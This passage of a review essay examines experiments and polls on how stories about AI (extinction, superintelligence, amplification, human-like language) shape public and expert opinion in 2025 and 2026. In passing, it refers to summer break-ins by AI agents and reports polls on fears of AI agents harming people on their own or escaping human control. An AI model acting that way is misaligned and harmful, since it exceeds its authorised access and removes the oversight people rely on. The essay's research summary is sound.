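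Removing impatient people could skew the results if their views on AI differ from other people's. Suppose they make up a third of every group and are 0.6 points more favourable to AI than everyone else. Removing them only from the article groups would make both groups look 0.2 points less favourable than the control group, whatever they had read. Two articles with equal and opposite effects of 0.6 points would then appear to have effects of +0.4 and −0.8, which are the figures in the first row. The removals could therefore explain why bad news appeared to have twice the effect of good news. If impatient people are less favourable to AI, the real imbalance is larger than it looks.

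The comparison between the two articles is safer, because the same rule applied to both groups. The groups were 1.2 points apart on the first question. Palm and her colleagues acknowledge that each article made several arguments at once, so nobody can tell which of them worked.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for government subsidies. Perhaps a specific benefit gives people a clearer reason to oppose regulation than a general promise of better lives.

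People's existing opinions limit how much a text can change their minds. In a 2023 Belgian experiment on government use of AI, Kleizen and colleagues found that people's existing attitudes to government, privacy and AI mattered more than the information they received.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Like Gebru and Torres, some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories of superintelligence distract people from present problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people.

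The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. One group read five items about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI.

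The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could easily have been chance. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

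The second experiment is the main evidence that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. After the headlines, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who tests 69 false hypotheses at the usual 5 per cent level should expect three or four to look true. After correction for this, the result just missed the usual threshold (adjusted P = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points. Judging from its figures, the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. In the second experiment, each person rated only one statement of each kind, while in the third everyone rated them all and was reminded of every danger.

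In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. Participants did rate present harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both kinds about equally.

In a factor analysis, worries about present harms and about extinction also fell on separate factors, as usefulness and awe had in Lee's analysis in 1963. If the two worries are largely separate, there is less reason to expect an increase in one to reduce the other.

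Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. Critics of extinction talk often mean that it takes up research grants, front-page space or legislative time, which are scarcer than concern. A member of parliament who worries equally about biased software and runaway machines may have time for only one bill.

### Extinction as a campaign message

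In October 2025, a group of campaigners asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

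Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, the score of a message is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero. Unlike a rating scale, the method stops people from calling everything important. But it gives only relative scores, so some theme must come last even if all six would persuade people to act.

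Jobs came first on average, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

This result is consistent with the one from Zurich because the two studies measured different things. Someone might rate the danger to jobs at 8 out of 10 and the danger of extinction at 4. Alarming headlines might raise the extinction rating to 4.3 and leave the jobs rating at 8. Hoes and Gilardi would record more fear of extinction and no distraction from the danger to jobs. But the same person, asked to choose between a message about jobs and one about extinction, would still choose the one about jobs.

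Three messages are a small sample for a whole theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health, and without it the theme scored about zero. Better wording might also improve the score for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the wording.

They explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they have not tested any of these explanations on AI. A 2023 experiment by Choi suggests another possible explanation, because people saw greater risks in AI when its effects were described as near in time.

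The authors work for campaigning and policy organisations. They want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But the result does support the strategy they recommend, which is to start with jobs and children and hope that the resulting laws, such as compulsory safety tests, also protect people from larger dangers. A finding from their focus groups complicates this plan, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

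The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues, gives different advice in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and explaining how people can design AI openly to reduce bias and serve the public. This is closer to Engelbart's outlook than to a warning about godlike machines, because it treats AI as something people can shape. The research included 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, but that total covers interviews and focus groups as well as survey experiments, so fewer people took part in the experiments themselves.

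### Human words for machines

Critics such as Rehak object to words that make computers sound human, as others did in 1946 when newspapers called ENIAC a "brain". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change what readers believe.

They prepared packets of seven or eight pages from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each packet had two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Americans recruited online between January and May 2026 answered questions before and after reading. They also took a nine-question reading test, and the researchers dropped everyone who got fewer than seven answers right,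 which left 815 people. Unlike Palm and her colleagues, the researchers applied this rule to every group.

The researchers compared two explanations of the results with a *Bayes factor*:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if the text has an effect ÷ probability of the data if it has none

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. A factor well below 1 is evidence against an effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot provide.

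When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions on 12 of the 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control and whether AI will replace workers. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will teach as well as people do. So reading human-sounding language once has little or no immediate effect on these opinions. People in 1946, though, had never seen a computer, and they came across the phrase "electronic brain" repeatedly over many years. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure might have an effect their experiment could not detect.

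Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). The first result is also stronger because the researchers asked the same question before and after the reading. They asked different questions about safety testing each time, so people might have answered the second set more pessimistically whatever they had read.

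It remained unclear whether the catastrophic articles made readers more afraid of losing control of AI. Readers may have come to believe that AI is bad for society without adopting the reason a writer like Yudkowsky would give.

### Videos and a public lecture

Two studies gave people longer or more vivid accounts of extinction, but neither had a comparison group. In the first, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. In each survey, participants read one news article or watched one video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 per cent beforehand to 20.3 per cent afterwards. Videos raised the estimate by about five percentage points more than articles did.

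The study also reports that "awareness" rose in 40 per cent of people on average. This second figure is less reliable, because the researchers counted any move upwards as a success and any move downwards as no change. If a video had no effect, but 30 per cent of people happened to answer higher the second time and 30 per cent lower, this method would record a success rate of 30 per cent. The average estimate avoids this fault because rises and falls cancel out.

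In the second study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned the audience at a Harvard event held on 11 March 2026 to discuss Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. One objection was that language models might understand human values better than earlier systems would have, because they learned from human writing.

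Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but it could move only in large steps because people chose from seven ranges instead of giving an exact number.

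Opinions changed most among people who knew least about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

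The pattern is plausible because newcomers had the most to learn. But the survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard several unfamiliar arguments might have decided that they had known only "a little" beforehand. That would produce some of the same pattern. The fall among the experts comes from two people.

This audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and began with an average estimate of about 50 per cent. Respondents in Georgiadis's surveys began at 13.5 per cent, although her question was narrower. The Harvard result is therefore weak evidence of how the general public would respond. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the average change is too high.

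Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin led the conversation. The surveys were anonymous, and they published the questions and the study's main weaknesses, but an independent team would have been more convincing. The most serious weakness is that nobody answered both surveys without hearing the talk in between. People may change an answer because they have had an hour to think, or because they can guess what the organisers hope to find. Kestin and Soares could have asked half of the people who booked to answer both surveys before the talk, an hour apart.

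### How to test a documentary

Harris's hopes for *The AI Doc* rested on the example of *An Inconvenient Truth*, and researchers have tested parts of that film. Yeo, Binder and colleagues (2018), in *An inconvenient source?*, wanted to know whether it mattered who was speaking. They made four versions of a clip that lasted 3 minutes and 26 seconds, with the same words and graphics in each:

- Al Gore, the former presidential candidate, gives a lecture, as in the film.
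- An actor gives the lecture as "Howard Matthews, climate scientist from Harvard University".
- The same actor says the words in an interview in an office.
- An unseen narrator reads them over the graphics.

In December 2008 they assigned the versions at random to students at two American universities and kept the 274 who watched to the end. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to look for more information, discuss the subject with others and persuade their friends to cut carbon emissions.

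People were more willing to discuss the subject after Gore's lecture (an average of 4.30) than after the anonymous narration (3.48), which was the only clear difference between any two versions. Gore's version also left people more anxious, sad or angry, and the researchers estimated that these feelings accounted for about a third of the difference in willingness. The scientist's version and Gore's did not differ reliably on any measure.

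The experiment had no comparison group of students who watched something else, so it shows which version of the clip worked better but not whether the film changed anyone's mind. Jessica Nolan's 2010 study of the whole film found that it increased viewers' knowledge, concern and willingness to reduce their emissions, but that willingness did not necessarily lead to action.

Both methods would work for *The AI Doc*. To measure the effect of the whole film, researchers could offer several thousand volunteers a free documentary and choose at random whether they get this one or one on an unrelated subject, such as the deep sea. To learn which parts matter, they could show edited versions. One might leave out Harris's closing call to action, and another might put the optimists before the pessimists. A third could disclose who funded Harris's organisation, to test whether the omission Weiss-Blatt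 complained about affected viewers' opinions.

### How long the effects last

None of these experiments reports a follow-up survey weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it did not check whether its own did. Answers given minutes after reading may reflect what is on people's minds more than a settled opinion. Someone who reads an article with the opposite message the next day might return to their original view.

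Brewer and colleagues (2022) covered a longer period by surveying a national panel of Americans more than once. Use of technology news predicted changes in support for AI. But the researchers did not assign people to read the news, so those who follow technology may have changed their views for other reasons.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have directly compared accounts of AI amplifying people with accounts of building superintelligence. Most compare hopeful accounts with fearful ones, and a hopeful article about AI can describe either future. Palm and her colleagues' positive article described how AI would improve diagnosis and make teaching more personal, but not whether doctors and teachers would remain in charge.

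Two studies come close to comparing how these two pictures of the future affect opinion. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment on factory robots that work beside people, an arrangement similar to the partnership between people and computers that Licklider proposed. Participants read either a positive or a negative article about the same kind of robot, so the experiment did not compare two different futures. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found Americans more willing to agree with statements about AI as a means to technical advances than with statements that treat it as a supreme value. However, it was a survey of existing opinions, and the statements differed in many other ways.

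A proper test would need at least four articles, each read by a different group. Two would describe a future in which AI helps people think and people make the decisions, and two would describe a future in which machines far surpass people and run most things for them. For each future, one article would be hopeful and one fearful. The hopeful articles would promise the same cures and wealth, so that readers could not prefer one future merely because it offered more. The fearful articles would have to describe different dangers, dependence on machines in the first future and loss of control in the second, but they could match in length and tone. A fifth group would read an article of the same length about something else. Everyone would take the same reading test.

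Afterwards the researchers would ask separately whether the future is possible, whether it is desirable and who should decide about it. They could also reuse Lee's 1963 questions to test whether accounts of amplification mainly affect the belief that computers are useful tools and accounts of superintelligence mainly affect awe. A sixth group could read about both futures, as people do when they follow the real debate.

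The experiment would need many people. Suppose answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² ÷ *d*² ≈ 35 ÷ *d*²

To detect a difference of 0.2 points, the researchers would need about 880 people in each group. If only half the effect remained a month later, they would need about 3,500 in each group, or roughly 21,000 in all six, plus more to allow for those who did not come back.

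## What the public and experts want, 2025 and 2026

Most polls about AI ask whether it is moving too fast, whether it might do harm and whether the government should control it. They do not ask which future people would prefer, so anyone who wants to know whether the public favours amplification or superintelligence has to infer the answer from questions written for other purposes.

### A British survey before ChatGPT

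For "Scary Robots" (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a representative sample of about a thousand British people. The survey described four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI, and asked how people felt about each. Respondents were more excited than concerned about only two of the eight, the hopes for an easier life and a longer one. Concern outweighed excitement for the other two hopes, that AI would satisfy people's desires and that it would give its owners power over others.

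Of the eight stories about AI in the British survey, the best known were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Respondents mostly felt they had no influence over any of this, because they thought companies and governments were too powerful or that technology would advance whatever anyone did. None of the stories was about amplification, so the survey cannot show how the British felt about it.

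About 42 per cent of the sample could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter thought it meant robots. The confusion has lasted. Researchers who reviewed 14 American surveys from 2019 to 2024 doubted that the public shares a single understanding of the term, as Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) note in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*. Two people who tell a pollster that they fear AI may therefore have different things in mind, such as a chatbot and a killer robot.

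### American opinion in the autumn of 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents and Amodei's call to slow down. It draws its panel by random sampling instead of accepting volunteers. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

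About eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

A few days earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although many were hopeful about what AI would do for science.

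In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society. Fifty-seven per cent said bad and 42 per cent said good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both shares were lower in a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, which asked 1,277 adults a similar question. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11 per cent said the effect was positive.

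The share of Americans who said AI is good for society was 11 per cent in the Reuters poll and 42 per cent in the ABC poll, taken three weeks apart. Opinion did not change that much in three weeks. Half of the people in the Reuters poll were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side. Many people apparently have no firm opinion and will lean one way or the other only if a pollster leaves them little choice. A newspaper could therefore report either figure with a real poll to support it.

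General opinion of AI had changed surprisingly little during the year. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. The negative share in the Reuters poll rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but a change that small could easily be chance with samples of about 1,300. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that views of AI's effect on the country over the next decade had not changed since the spring.

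Most American voters wanted to slow the development of AI long before the summer's break-ins. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72 per cent wanted to slow it down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

### "Too fast", "stop", "until safe" and "under control"

Several of the autumn polls seem to measure the same wish for caution, but their results range from 30 per cent to about 80. For one of them, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults on behalf of Politico in mid-September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the figures. The table also includes an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

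| Poll | What people were asked to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Whether to pause AI development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
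| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Which of four options AI companies should follow | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | How important it is that government keeps AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

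One person could give an answer in every row without contradicting herself. For example, a nurse who uses AI for her notes might think that companies release new systems before anyone has checked them. She would say that AI is developing too fast, that slowing it down would be good and that human control is extremely important. She could choose "slow down" on Quinnipiac's question. On Politico's, she might join the 22 per cent who said they didn't know, because she wants neither a pause nor business as usual.

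People can say AI is developing "too fast" without favoring any particular remedy. How many choose "stop" depends on the other options in the poll. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, less than a third chose to stop.

The polls also attached different conditions to a ban. Quinnipiac's ban would last until someone can *evaluate* the safety of powerful AI, which might take a few months. The Future of Life Institute's would last until superhuman AI is *proven* safe and controllable, which might never happen. Yet more than twice as many people accepted the stricter condition. They probably found it easy to do without a machine that does not exist yet, whereas "powerful AI systems" could include ones they use. The institute's 64 per cent also includes people who would never build superhuman AI, so it overstates support for a conditional ban alone.

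In AP-NORC's figures, about 80 per cent of people gave human control of AI a high priority, partly because the question included no trade-off. Fewer people, 64 per cent, said AI was moving too fast, so at least about 16 per cent wanted control without objecting to the speed. Engelbart, Altman and the people who want a prohibition could all have joined the 80 per cent, since they agree that people should stay in control and disagree about how.

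Questions that state a trade-off are more informative. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the Reuters poll, 73 per cent thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent put staying ahead first. But pollsters can also word a question so that one option sounds foolish. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes a poll in which 77 per cent preferred getting AI right, even if slowly, and 23 per cent preferred rushing and risking mistakes.

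### Superintelligence by name

A poll published in late October addressed the main dispute more directly. Bryson Gillette, an American public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 per cent believed people would keep little or no control over it.

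The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, "including scientific research, strategy, and persuasion". This is close to Bostrom's definition, and respondents saw it before they answered. But people use strategy and persuasion to gain an advantage over others, and fewer respondents might have been opposed if the definition had mentioned medicine and engineering. The question was also about companies, and Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of those people might accept the same machine from a public laboratory.

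Public affairs firms are paid to influence opinion, so it matters who funded the survey and what respondents were told before the question. Its result is plausible given the Future of Life Institute's, but that institute also has a cause to promote. Together, the two results suggest that more Americans oppose superintelligence than support it, but they aren't reliable enough to show whether the share opposed is 58 per cent or, say, 48.

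### How many people fear extinction

Polls on whether Americans fear that AI will destroy humanity agree more closely than headlines in the autumn suggested. Those headlines put the share who fear this at a third, more than half or nearly three-quarters.

In the ABC poll, 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 per cent saw a significant risk, for a total of 37 per cent. The Blaze's "more than half" also includes the 26 per cent who saw a moderate risk. Quinnipiac found 38 per cent "very concerned" that future AI could threaten human survival, and its 73 per cent figure includes those who were "somewhat concerned". A little over a third of Americans therefore appear seriously worried, and about as many again appear somewhat worried.

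Extinction is not most people's main worry about AI. The ABC poll asked about five dangers, and extinction came last. Hacking came first, with 73 per cent seeing a high risk, followed by the loss of many jobs at 65 per cent. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm by themselves, the danger that Good and Bostrom wrote about.

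### The November elections

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about them in the American midterm elections on 3 November, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that, in exit polls, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This is compatible with the finding that most voters had a different main reason, since a voter can have several major factors. People can also object to a data centre's noise or water use without having any view on superintelligence.

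Concern about AI can shape policy even when it does not decide votes. Buchanan's respondents said Democrats should crack down on AI companies, as well as on health insurers and drug makers. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, thought voters' anger came from a feeling that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than from any single thing AI had done. British respondents in "Scary Robots" had felt much the same about AI seven years earlier.

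### Sweden, Russia and Asia

Americans are unusually gloomy about AI, so their answers are a poor guide to what people elsewhere think. The best evidence on how people outside the United States view superintelligence comes from Sweden. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey conducted between June and October 2024, in which 1,026 of 4,046 randomly sampled adults took part. Participants said whether they thought AI would lead to each of six developments, and when.

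| Development | Expect it at some time | Expect it within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 57.3% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% |
| Machines that do all jobs as well as people | 28.4% | 13.1% |

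In the last two rows, more Swedes expected a superintelligent machine that nobody could control than expected machines that could do every job. This is odd, because a superintelligent machine ought to be able to do most jobs. Some may have reasoned that a machine could be highly intelligent but still unable to do certain jobs, such as mending a roof. Others were perhaps expressing unease about AI more than making a forecast.

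The question about superintelligence also combines two predictions, that such machines will exist and that people will lose control of them. The 66 per cent of Swedish respondents who said no therefore include both people who doubt that superintelligence is possible and people who share Altman's hopes and expect it to go well. The results don't show how many hold each view.

Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method to sort people into three groups by their pattern of answers. Optimists, at 47 per cent, mostly expected benefits and few dangers. Sceptics, at 11 per cent, expected little of either. The remaining 42 per cent were ambivalent. About four in five of this group expected medical breakthroughs, and about two in three expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Lee found in 1963 that people who considered computers useful could still be in awe of them, and the ambivalent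 group resembles the people he described.

Russians gave a more worried answer to a simpler question in early November 2026. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,800 adults on whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. It gives 18 per cent for "definitely" justified and 41 per cent for "rather" justified, which add up to 59 per cent, although the newspaper puts the total at more than 60. Thirty-one per cent thought the fears exaggerated.

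Older Russians were the most worried, with 68 per cent of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In the United States, younger people were more pessimistic. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. The questions differ, but young Americans may be thinking more about their jobs than about AI escaping human control.

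People in much of Asia view AI far more favourably. *الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الشرق والغرب !*, a column in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, cites a 2026 poll in which 85 per cent of Chinese and 80 per cent of Indian respondents thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 38 per cent of Americans. The column does not name the poll, so the figures should be treated with some caution. It attributes the gap to what people had before AI. A rice farmer in Bihar who has never met an agricultural expert can now get expert advice, which amplifies what the farmer can do, while a London lawyer faces competition because AI makes his expertise less scarce. Japan, a rich Asian country where only 50 per cent saw more good than harm, fits that explanation better than it fits a simple division between East and West.

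These figures are about products people can already use. A Chinese respondent who likes her translation app might fear superintelligence as much as any American does.

### Assistants, dependence and brain implants

Pollsters rarely ask about amplification directly, but some questions come close. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 Americans whether AI would make people better or worse at certain things. For solving problems, which was Engelbart's main aim, 29 per cent said better and 38 per cent worse. For thinking creatively, only 16 per cent said better and 53 per cent worse. In the same survey, almost three-quarters said they would let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities.

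The ABC poll has a similar pattern. Only 20 per cent saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and 38 per cent saw little or no chance, even though workers with AI got more done in the experiments. More people, 34 per cent, saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. But 62 per cent saw a high risk of people "losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI", as did 67 per cent of people under 50, who use AI more.

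So people accept AI as a convenience but doubt that it will improve their minds. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI was wonderful for some purposes but could make people lazy, because they no longer have to look for information. This old worry about mental atrophy is as much a reason to want better-designed assistants as to want none. A pollster could find out which people want by asking them to choose between an adviser that supplies answers and a Socratic one that asks questions.

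Merging is much less popular. In November 2021 Pew asked more than 10,000 Americans about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Thirteen per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, 56 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. About 20 per cent would have wanted such an implant themselves, down from 32 per cent when Pew asked a similar question in 2016.

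Support depended heavily on the implant's purpose. In the 2021 survey, 77 per cent favoured using brain chips to help paralysed people move. The public evidently draws the same line between treatment and enhancement that philosophers do. Pew carried out both surveys before Neuralink's first patient played chess by thought, which may have made implants seem less strange. But his implant was a treatment, which most people already supported. Musk's main argument is that people might become obsolete without a chip. Pew did not suggest this, and some respondents might have answered differently if they had believed it.

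### What experts expect and what they want

Pew asked the public and AI experts many of the same questions in the second half of 2024 and published the comparison in April 2025. It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts living in the United States who had recently written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

| Statement | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
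| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me personally | 24% | 76% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |
| I worry that the government will not regulate AI enough | 58% | 56% |

Experts and the public are far apart on the first three statements, which are mainly about what will happen, but almost identical on the last two, which are about what people want. Experts are more optimistic about AI's effects but no more willing to leave AI to the companies.

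They may also be right about their own prospects. Someone who builds AI for a living will probably benefit from it, and a truck driver has good reason to doubt that he will. Part of the gap on the third statement therefore reflects different circumstances rather than disagreement.

Researchers disagree a good deal about when machines will match people. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Fors Connolly and colleagues summarise, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task, and do so more cheaply, by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that even specialists have no settled forecast and answer partly according to the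 picture the question brings to mind.

Experts and the public may be closer on extinction than the headlines imply. Grace and her colleagues asked one group of researchers to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5 per cent and the average was about 14 per cent. Participants in Georgiadis's small surveys initially gave an average of 13.5 per cent for extinction alone.

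The third of Americans who see a "high risk" may not think the probability is higher than the researchers do. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5 per cent chance of crashing, and someone could reasonably call a 5 per cent chance of extinction high. A researcher with the same estimate might call it low because better outcomes are much more likely. Their disagreement is about how much risk is tolerable.

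Okaz reports that in a survey of experts published in September 2026, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similar loss of control. Although this is twice the earlier figure, the 2023 survey also got a median of 10 per cent when the question mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI. Without the exact wording of the 2026 question, nobody can tell whether researchers have become more worried.

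Researchers and the public differ more clearly over speed. In the 2023 survey, about 35 per cent of researchers said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and about 38 per cent said faster progress would. In the same year, American voters preferred slowing down to speeding up by nine to one. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people in March 2025. About 70 per cent opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it, almost the reverse of the Future of Life Institute's result for the public. But about three-quarters also thought that designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits should come before the direct pursuit of AGI.

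All these surveys define an expert as someone who does AI research. That makes sense for questions about what the next system will be able to do, but less sense for questions about jobs, which a labour economist may know more about. Expertise in AI research also gives no special authority on how much danger other people should accept to get cures sooner.

The answers also depend on which researchers reply. Only about 15 per cent of those whom Grace and her colleagues invited took part. Among Pew's experts, 63 per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so a field with more women might have looked less optimistic. Pew's experts also differed by employer. Of those at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those who worked for companies.
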